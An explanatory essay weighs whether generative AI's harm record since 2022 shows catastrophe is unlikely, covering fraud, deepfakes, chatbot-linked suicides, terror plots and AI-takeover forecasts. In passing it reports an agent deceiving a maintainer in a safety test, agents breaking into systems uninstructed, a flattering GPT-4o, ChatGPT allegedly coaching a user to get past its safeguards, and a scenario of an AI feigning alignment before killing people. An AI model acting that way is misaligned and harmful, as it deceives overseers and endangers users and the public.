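# Does Generative AI's Record Since 2022 Show That Catastrophe Is Unlikely?

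## What is the disagreement about?

Generative AI models produce text, images, code or actions on request. They came into wide public use with ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and more than a billion people now use them. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, nobody has traced a catastrophe to generative AI. A catastrophe here means an event that kills thousands of people or more, or that permanently ends human control over AI systems. Some people find this record reassuring, while others think it shows very little because the systems that worry them have only just arrived or do not exist yet.

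The argument intensified in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from its rival Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), supported Coxon and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to slow AI development together. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) recounts these events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but is unmoved by them. He worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others.

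### The two arguments

The track-record argument infers a low chance of disaster later from the absence of disaster so far. Written out, it runs:

1. Since November 2022 more than a billion people have used generative AI, for a very wide range of purposes.
2. No catastrophe has come of it.
3. If generative AI were at all likely to cause a catastrophe, use on that scale would probably have caused one by now.
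4. The coming years will resemble the past four in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore the chance that generative AI will cause a catastrophe is low.

The short form of the argument goes directly from the first two lines to the last. That step depends on lines 3 and 4, which are much easier to doubt than the plain facts in lines 1 and 2.

The usual reply compares believers in the record to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day until Thanksgiving. In the same form:

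1. A run of good outcomes supports a forecast only if the process behind the run carries on unchanged.
2. Some processes yield nothing but good outcomes until shortly before they turn harmful, and fattening a turkey is one of them.
3. Generative AI could be another, because each generation of models is more capable than the last, and a catastrophe may need abilities that earlier models lacked.
4. Therefore four years without a catastrophe do not show that the chance of one is low.

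A person can accept every line of the turkey reply and still think the danger is tiny for other reasons, because the reply is an objection to an inference and includes no estimate of the danger. The reply also risks proving too much, since anything that has gone well so far, including lifts and tinned food, could still end in disaster. It therefore depends on its third line, which is a claim about AI and needs evidence about AI.

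### Who holds what

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) describes the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of failed prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war". Worries about Japan, China and terrorism followed, and as these subsided, Mueller writes, the alarmists "were left with AI". Two Washington think tanks make the same argument. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including a 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* compares it to the supposed Mayan prediction that time would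 end in 2012.

Mueller's argument also relies on a track record, but it is the record of people making predictions rather than of generative AI. He could have written most of his essay even if nobody had ever released ChatGPT. His account of why earlier fears came to nothing is also less reassuring than it first looks, because it makes safety depend on people choosing to act. He approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial on society's ability to restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to".

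Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, is critical of generative AI's record since 2022. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) holds that AI is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real, but he rejects the claim that it will cause human extinction by 2030. He doubts that machines are trying to take over or will be soon. Even if they were, and were superintelligent (far more capable than people), he argues that someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone do that well. This objection depends little on how the years since 2022 have gone, because it concerns a missing explanation.

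In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) grants that the dangers of AI are real but calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. The two disagree partly about what intelligence is. Pinker describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 was, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will at some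 point surpass humans. He concedes that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason why it should do so just short of the human level.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for calm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not as a separate species. Anyone who accepts that view has some reason to expect AI's future to resemble its past, which is the fourth line of the track-record argument.

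Paul Christiano is at the other end. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he developed the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the company's board. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to the journalist Paul Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for the next year alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), introducing an interview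 with him in *Paul Christiano*, cites a higher estimate that concerns AI's ability to take over, a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

Christiano's estimates are high, but concern about catastrophe is not unusual in his field. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 10 percent or higher.

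That wording combines two outcomes that the public debate tends to confuse. Marcus and Christiano could both be right. Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030. Christiano predicts an AI takeover. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in it, but he would count it as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died.

### Three questions in one

Whether the record is mild depends on how it is measured. No catastrophes occurred in the four years. Marcus looks at present harms and does not find them mild. Christiano looks at how models behave, and told his audience that the field had recently seen roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something very bad. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes one of his examples, an AI agent (a model that takes many steps toward a goal with little human direction) that deceived a software maintainer during a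 safety test.

Even if the record is mild, it may be a poor guide to the near future, because the systems keep changing. A count of the mistakes made by 2023 models is better evidence about the models of 2024 than about those of 2027. How much better depends on how fast abilities grow and how quickly people hand consequential work to the systems.

A track record may predict next year's ordinary harms accurately without showing how likely a catastrophe is. A bank can count its cashiers' errors and predict next month's total to within a few percent, but the count doesn't help it estimate the chance of a run on its deposits, because runs have different causes. The track-record argument needs either a link between the small harms that have occurred and the enormous one that has not, or a reason to think that the enormous one could already have happened.

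Some people answer one of these questions pessimistically and another optimistically. Marcus thinks the record is bad but that extinction is not worth fearing. The reverse combination appears in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with a group of forecasters and that Pinker quotes and rejects. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until the alignment problem looks solved. By then most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and the world is more stable than ever before. The AI then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Because the record is at its best just before the catastrophe, the scenario is hard to refute by observation, which is also a fair reason to ask for some other kind of evidence for it.

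### Misuse, accident and loss of control

A catastrophe could come about in at least three ways, and the absence of one so far is stronger evidence against some than others. In each case, the strength of the evidence depends on exposure, meaning the amount of use, time or opportunity in which the harm could have occurred.

In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and a model helps. A billion people asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets provide almost no evidence about this risk. The evidence depends on how many people have wanted to cause mass death, had access to a model able to help them, and tried. If few have, there has been no catastrophe because there have been few attempts, and a few determined people or a more capable model could change that.

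An accident is a failure that nobody intended and that people can still stop and repair once they notice it, such as a wrong medical dose or a faulty change to a power grid's software. The record is most informative about accidents, because every ordinary use of AI is a kind of test for them. But it covers only the settings where people have already used AI, so millions of harmless essays don't show whether AI can safely change a grid's software.

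Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. Christiano's takeover belongs in this category, although he calls it an "AI accident" because nobody would have intended it. If escaping human control takes a certain level of ability, and no model released so far has reached that level, then there has been no exposure to this risk so far, and the absence of a catastrophe is not evidence about what happens above that level. Models' behavior below that level may still be informative, and Christiano relies on this kind of evidence.

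### How evidence shifts a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes these points exact. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the hypothesis as probable as it was before.

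The absence of an event can be strong evidence. A woman thinks the odds that a mouse lives in her kitchen are even, or 1 to 1. She leaves a piece of cheese on the floor overnight and finds it whole in the morning. If a resident mouse would eat the cheese on 60 percent of nights, the probability of finding it whole is 0.4 with a mouse and 1 without one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4. Her odds fall to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29 percent. After four such nights, if each night is independent of the others, the odds are 0.4⁴ to 1, and the probability of a mouse is down to 2.5 percent.

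If the cheese were in a closed tin, it would be whole in the morning with or without a mouse, so the ratio would be 1. Even after a thousand nights, she would learn nothing about whether there is a mouse, because her exposure was zero every night.

The 60 percent is a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. When she multiplied the same ratio four times over, she also assumed stationarity, meaning that the process that produced past outcomes will also produce future ones. That assumption fails if the cheese is on a high shelf and the mouse is young. The mouse cannot climb that far yet, so the cheese stays whole for weeks, until the mouse is able to reach it.

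In these terms, people who make the track-record argument claim that exposure has been large, so the likelihood ratio is well below 1, and that the process is stationary. Those who give the turkey reply dispute that the process is stationary and, at least for loss of control, that exposure has been large.

The forecasts can also be expressed as annual risks. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade comes to about 1 percent a year if the risk is constant. Christiano's risk rises over time. His forecasts of 10 percent for the next year and 50 percent over three years together imply a risk of about 25 percent in each of the second and third years, given no catastrophe before then. This calculation is rough, because the 50 percent figure assumes development at full speed. On a view like this, most of the danger lies ahead, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is consistent with it.

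Mueller points out that such forecasts are hard to refute. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, the alarmists will be "free to proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right". He means this as a jibe, but survival would be only weak evidence against them. A decade of survival has a probability of 0.9 on their view and close to 1 on his, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.9. A reader who began at even odds between the two views would still give the alarmists' view 47 percent at the end of the decade. Settling the disagreement sooner would require observations whose probabilities differ more between the two views.

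## What harm has generative AI done since 2022?

The list of known harms from generative AI is long, and how bad it looks depends on how much people use the technology. In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, Andy Masley (2025) put the number of weekly chatbot users at a billion, or one in eight people. With that many users, even a very low rate of harm can hurt thousands of people. If each user has only one conversation a week, that makes 52 billion conversations a year, and a harm that followed one conversation in a million would produce 52,000 cases.

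Two public databases try to count AI incidents of every kind. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the larger one, which had about 16,358 entries in July 2026. Software gathers the entries from news articles, and they include "hazards" (events that could lead to harm) as well as actual harms, so the total is less alarming than it looks. One entry from that month is a story about economists and technology leaders warning of job losses. The OECD says incidents seem to be getting more press attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

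The AI Incident Database is more selective. It gained 346 cases in 2025, according to TechRound (2026), which reports a review of every entry by the news site Cybernews. Fake audio, video or images played a part in 179 cases and fraud in 132, and 107 involved both. Cybernews considers 37 cases about violent or unsafe content the most severe, but these include both the suicide of a 16-year-old and a test in which an IT professional got a chatbot called Nomi to write instructions for murder and nobody came to harm. The entries are also often vague about the technology. TIME found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Databases like these are useful for finding cases, but judging the amount of harm requires counting one kind of harm at a time.

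### Fraud, deepfakes and cybercrime

Fraud is the best-measured harm, because victims can report how much money they lost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That was the first year for which the FBI counted AI separately. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the center received 1,008,597 complaints in total that year, with losses of $20.877 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI therefore made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of the losses.

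Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or about 70 percent. Criminals use AI to run thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to recommend a fake investment. Business email scams, in which criminals pose as a company's boss to get an employee to send money, account for $30 million. People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but bore 39 percent of the losses.

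The $893 million could overstate or understate the losses caused by AI. It includes the whole loss from any complaint that mentions AI, although some victims would have fallen for an older version of the same scam. It leaves out victims who never realised that the charming stranger or the celebrity video was artificial. The FBI thinks there are many such victims, and points out that investment scams of all kinds took more than $8 billion. That total supports the FBI's view less than the FBI suggests, because most investment scams might not have involved AI.

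Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm from sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. Extortion, a category that includes threats to publish sexual images, was the second most common kind of AI-related complaint to the FBI, with 1,764 cases, but it made up only a third of one percent of the losses from AI-related complaints. The FBI also marked 214 AI-related complaints as crimes against children, with total losses of less than $10,000. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images, on such a scale that regulators in several countries opened investigations.

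Attacks on computers hardly appear in the FBI's AI figures. Data breaches, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) make up 130 of the 22,364 complaints. The 16 ransomware complaints list no losses. But a company that finds its files locked usually cannot tell whether the attacker used a model, so victims' complaints are a poor way to detect AI's role in hacking. The model's developer is sometimes better able to tell. In November 2025, according to TIME, Anthropic revealed that it had intercepted a large-scale cyberattack whose operators used Claude Code, its programming assistant. Humans ran that attack, whereas in the more recent cases AI agents broke into systems without being instructed to.

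### Suicides and delusions

The most serious alleged harms from chatbots involve people who killed themselves or became delusional after long conversations with them. Most of the public evidence comes from lawsuits. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old in the AI Incident Database, sued OpenAI in August 2025.

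The Associated Press reported seven more suits against OpenAI that November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was too eager to please and psychologically manipulative. They also claim that ChatGPT drove people with no earlier mental health problems to suicide and delusions.

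The suits have multiplied since. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some plaintiffs now blame ChatGPT for violence by users against other people. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports James Gates' allegation that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him.

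In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states also accused OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claims that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect.

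Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states coordinated their actions, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the complaints are not eight separate findings. A count of lawsuits measures how many people blame a chatbot and have found a lawyer. The number of people whom chatbots have harmed could be much larger or much smaller.

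Some of these deaths and breakdowns would have happened anyway. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among a billion chatbot users, that rate implies about 90,000 deaths a year even if chatbots have no effect, and some of those people will have told a chatbot how they felt. If chatbots raised the rate by 1 percent, 900 more people would die each year, and if they lowered it by 1 percent, by giving isolated people somewhere to turn at night, 900 fewer would. Nobody could detect either change in national statistics.

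Masley applies the same reasoning to delusions. About 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder. He uses published estimates of how many patients have religious delusions to conclude that 12 to 18 million people are especially prone to them. He takes the upper figure, one person in 444, so a billion weekly users would include about 2.25 million such people. He compares this with 10,000 people who believe that a chatbot is God, or one user in 100,000, a figure he bases on a press report. He concludes that the reported cases are unsurprising for a product with a billion users.

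Masley calls his numbers very rough. If they are right, all the reported cases could have come from people who were already vulnerable, but those people still might not have become delusional without a chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often delusions begin among chatbot users and among similar non-users, and Masley has neither rate.

Reports of spiritual delusions about AI rose in April and May 2025. He suggests that this happened because ChatGPT's weekly users doubled at around that time, but an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI withdrew in late April, would also have produced more cases. His figures cannot separate the two effects.

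### Attacks planned with chatbots

The widest count of violent attacks comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases, as of 1 July 2026, in which terrorists, other extremists or people planning mass violence used AI as an "operational assistant". The organisation links these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths.

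The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, uses a narrower definition. Its article *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) considers only the preparation of violence in Europe and North America. It leaves out propaganda, which is probably the most common use of AI by extremists. ICCT has identified at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025, and the article analyses twelve. A plot can be included even if it hurt no one. The article opens with a teenager in Montreal whom police arrested in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI. The regional limit excludes a bombing in New Delhi and Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group whose militants have told researchers that they use chatbots.

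That bombing took place on 10 November 2025, when a car blew up near the Red Fort in Delhi. Counts of the dead range from 11 to 15. The Week (2026) reports that the bomber, Umar un Nabi, killed himself and 11 others and injured 29. Nabi was a doctor and an assistant professor at a university near Delhi. India's National Investigation Agency has charged ten people, including Nabi, and alleges that all ten had links to an offshoot of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch.

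*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) cites the bombing as an example, reporting Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the group used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026) gives a narrower account, in which one of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, allegedly used both ChatGPT and YouTube to research rockets and explosive mixtures. The group had experimented with several kinds of weapon, and the newspaper does not connect Wani's research to the car bomb.

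Other facts in the case make ChatGPT seem less important. According to The Week, Nabi began reviving the dormant network and training recruits in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. The group had ordinary extremist manuals on keeping secrets and carrying out attacks. Nabi had chosen the Red Fort as a target because it symbolizes the Indian state, but he had not set a date, and he allegedly panicked after police arrested several people in Srinagar.

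### Used, made a difference, caused

People who discuss the Red Fort bombing as an AI case may be making any of three claims. "AI was used" means only that someone involved used a model at some point. "AI made a difference" means the harm was more likely, or worse, than if the person had relied on search engines, books and friends. "AI caused it" means the harm would almost certainly not have happened without the model.

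A small formula shows how far apart these claims are. Let p₁ be the probability of the harm when the person has the model, and p₀ the probability when the person has only the alternatives. Then

share due to AI = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose that a type of plot succeeds 20 percent of the time without a chatbot and 25 percent of the time with one. Of the successful attacks that used a chatbot, the share that succeeded because of it is 0.05 / 0.25, or one fifth. "AI caused it" is true only if this share is close to one, and "AI made a difference" only if it is above zero. "AI was used" can be true whatever the share is. The share could be negative if the chatbot gives bad advice or the plotter's messages to it alert the police.

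In the Red Fort bombing, the evidence supports the claim that a member of the group used AI, but this is still an allegation. There is little evidence that AI made a difference to the car bomb, and no evidence that it caused the attack.

A woman in Florida lost $15,000 in a telephone scam after she heard a fake version of her daughter's voice, according to TechRound. Callers pretended to be relatives in trouble long before generative AI, so the scam could still have worked without it. But a mother knows her daughter's voice, and a stranger imitating it unaided would probably have failed. AI very likely made a difference, and perhaps it was decisive.

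The death of Adam Raine is the hardest of the three to classify. Nobody disputes that he used ChatGPT, but his parents say it encouraged him and OpenAI denies this. Whether ChatGPT caused his death depends on what he would have done without the conversations, and a transcript cannot show that. Researchers could estimate an average effect by comparing large groups of users and non-users, but this would not show what happened in his case.

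Organisations that track these harms often make the loosest claim in the language of the stricter ones. An entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), calls AI's role "pivotal" because it provided information that helped the attackers. But information can help an attack without being pivotal to it. The entry's text is machine-written, and the OECD says the monitor does not represent its official views.

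An analysis for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found no public case in which generative AI had given attackers an ability that would have been hard to get otherwise. That finding deserves some weight, but only a few cases were public at the time, far fewer than the 30 that Tech Against Terrorism has since collected.

Tests of the models themselves give more reason for concern. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 models, and judged that about a third of the responses gave help beyond what a web search easily finds. This is evidence that models can provide uplift, meaning that they can make a person more able to do harm than other available tools would. It does not show how many people with such help would succeed, since an attacker also needs materials, nerve and luck. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*,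 Subrahmanian (2026) expects that AI will not transform terrorism overnight but will make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier.

No one has measured AI's share in causing the 70 deaths in the tracker. If that share averaged one fifth across all the cases, which is an invented figure, about 14 of the deaths would be attributable to AI.

### Has there been a mass-casualty event?

Defenders of generative AI's record often say it has caused no mass-casualty event, meaning a single event that kills or injures many people but falls short of a catastrophe. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "many" and "caused".

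The Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank in Sydney, uses a low threshold for mass casualties. Its *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) includes the shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia, where two gunmen killed 15 people, among the "mass-casualty attacks" of 2025. The Red Fort bombing was about the same size, with at least 11 dead and dozens injured. At a threshold of ten deaths, there has been at least one mass-casualty event in which a member of the group allegedly used AI, but there is no known event of that size that AI demonstrably caused.

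The choice of causal standard doesn't matter at a threshold of a hundred deaths, because Tech Against Terrorism links only a little over 70 deaths to all of its cases combined. The claim is therefore well supported for large attacks but doubtful for small ones, and anyone who makes it should specify a minimum death toll.

The claim also leaves out harms that happen to people one at a time. If chatbots contributed to a thousand separate suicides, those deaths would not count as a mass-casualty event.

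### What terrorism totals can show

Worldwide deaths from terrorism, another place to look for an effect of chatbots, fell in the most recent full year. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths in 2025, 28 percent fewer than the year before, and 2,944 attacks, a fall of nearly 22 percent. In the West, however, deaths rose by 280 percent, to 57.

These figures are weak evidence about AI for optimists and pessimists alike, because terrorism is overwhelmingly a product of armed conflict. Only 1 percent of the deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict. Burkina Faso alone had 686 fewer deaths than in 2024, almost a third of the worldwide fall. Swings of that size would hide any effect of AI. Suppose that all 70 deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker had occurred in 2025, that the institute had counted every one, and that AI had caused them all. Without them, the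 worldwide total would have fallen by 29 percent instead of 28.

The Western figure has the opposite weakness, because it is small enough for one attack to change it substantially. A rise of 280 percent to 57 deaths means there were 15 in 2024, so the two gunmen at Bondi Beach killed as many people as all terrorist attacks in the West that year combined. The institute's press release, *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), attributes the rise largely to antisemitism, Islamophobia and political terrorism. It also describes young people who become radicalised online within months. Chatbots may have played some part in that, but counting deaths cannot separate their influence from that of short videos and group chats.

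The totals are more useful for setting an upper limit. The deadliest terrorist attack of 2025 killed 120 people, and it was the only one that year to kill more than 100, compared with five in 2024. The deadliest attack of 2023 killed over 1,100. So any help terrorists got from chatbots in 2025 did not lead to killing on an unprecedented scale.

### Is "mild" a fair word?

That description is fair for terrorism. People have used chatbots in attacks that killed dozens, but there is no good evidence yet that those attacks would have been fewer or less deadly without chatbots. The description is also reasonable for reported cybercrime, though less certain, because it is hard for victims to notice AI's role.

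The word does not fit fraud, which cost people who complained to a single American agency up to $893 million in a year. Nor does it fit sexual deepfakes, a cruel act that generative AI has made easy for anyone with a photograph of the victim. It is too early to apply the word to suicides and delusions. The number of deaths that chatbots have caused could be close to zero or hundreds a year, and the studies needed to find out have not yet been done.

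## How much harm goes unrecorded or comes to light late?

Every count of harm so far includes only cases that somebody noticed, connected with AI and made public. The number missing depends on the kind of harm. Police investigate a school shooting for months, whereas fraud victims may never learn that AI was involved.

### From event to public record

A harm has to get through four steps before it appears in a database, and cases drop out at each of them.

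Someone must notice a harm before it can be recorded. In a peaceful country, people notice almost every murder, but many victims of investment scams think they just made a bad investment. In a war, even killings can go uncounted. An interviewee in PBS's *What Makes Boko Haram's Atrocities So Hard To Track?* says journalists in northeastern Nigeria felt that the military was keeping them from reporting.

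Someone must then discover that AI played a part. The evidence is usually on the user's own phone or computer, or on the servers of the company that runs the chatbot. Police may never seize the device, or may search it for other things. The company has no record if the person used an open-weight model on a private machine. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of such a model. In *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the security expert Rebecca Hersman says that AI companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each have some of the information about terrorists' use of AI, but that nobody has a safe way to combine it.

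People who know about a harm may also disclose it late or not at all. Police may hold evidence back for a trial, and a company may settle a lawsuit before the chats become public. Developers have been slow to report even their own systems' misconduct. According to Information Age and Fortune, they took two months or more to tell the authorities about agents' misconduct on an Australian Medicare portal and a Philadelphia police site.

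Finally, a database has to include the case, and the two main databases choose cases very differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor run by software. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes only the groups tagged with an AI concept, about 1,000 a day, so a harm whose press coverage never mentions AI cannot be included. A small OpenAI model filters out groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD gives the daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

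Human editors decide what counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and actual or narrowly avoided harm. It also tells them to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This causal test is close to the "AI made a difference" standard, but editors apply it to what sources allege and do not investigate the facts themselves.

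The guide also excludes studies that find a pattern without identifying individual cases. If researchers showed that chatbots had slightly raised the suicide rate, the database would not record each extra death as an incident. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They warn researchers not to treat a lack of records as evidence that nothing happened.

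The detection probability is the chance that people notice a harm involving AI, attribute it to AI and make it public. It is the product of the chances at the first three steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that people notice 90 percent of some kind of harm, discover AI's part in 30 percent of the cases they notice, and disclose half of those. Then

detection probability = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135

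If a database picks up 60 percent of the disclosed cases, it contains about 8 percent of the total, and even if it picked up all of them, it would contain only 13.5 percent. In this example, better searching of devices and chat logs would raise the count far more than better databases would.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user was describing scenes of gun violence. Staff reviewed the chats and debated whether to alert the Canadian police. The company decided there was no credible and imminent threat and banned the account without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*.

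The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger stepbrother, and then five pupils and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She injured 27 others before killing herself, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*.

The public learned of the deaths at once, but learned of the banned account only about ten days after the shooting, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported the staff's debate. A police spokesman then confirmed that OpenAI had contacted the police after the attack and said that investigators were reviewing the content of electronic devices, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). By 26 February, OpenAI was saying that it had since changed its rules and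 that under the new rules it would have referred the case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026).

ChatGPT's messages to her stayed secret for much longer. In late September, more than seven months after the attack, the magazine *Mother Jones* published an account of the conversations. According to that account, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources.

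In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) reported a further allegation, that ChatGPT had advised on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. OpenAI tried and failed to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

The case was unusually easy to uncover. The attack took place in a rich, English-speaking country, the company already had a file on the attacker, and some of its employees had objected to its decision. There were also lawsuits to force disclosure. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that seven families sued in April and 30 more people who had been at the school sued in September. A less famous attack by someone with no flagged account could easily be counted as a shooting with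 no connection to AI.

A database can also include a case but miss its most important feature. The AI Incident Database's editors included Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI had flagged the chats and decided not to report them. Their summary describes a user writing about violence and a company failing to call the police. If *Mother Jones* is right, the chatbot also gave the user advice, which is a more serious role.

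### What former Boko Haram members revealed

Boko Haram's use of chatbots took much longer to come to light. The movement has two main factions, one of them the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). On 10 July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of how both factions had used AI since about 2023.

Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the group in northeastern Nigeria. According to ADF Magazine, they were mid-level commanders and technical specialists, and most had last been active in 2024. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Although she had by then worked on the group for almost a decade, she told France 24 that getting people to talk about the subject still took a lot of trust-building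 (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026).

The former members described an organised system. Operatives linked to Islamic State came to the camps to train selected commanders, and one session had 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and taught people how to get around chatbots' refusals. Both factions then set up AI units, which ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people each. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so a commander or the unit put their questions to a chatbot and sent back the answers. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they used the answers to identify captured weapons, strengthen explosives, adjust tactics and review attacks afterwards.

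Earlier research had mostly found terrorists using AI for propaganda. According to France 24, that research relied largely on what groups posted in internet forums and Telegram channels. Researchers who looked only online were bound to find mostly propaganda, because groups want it to be seen, unlike a question they ask an AI about a captured gun.

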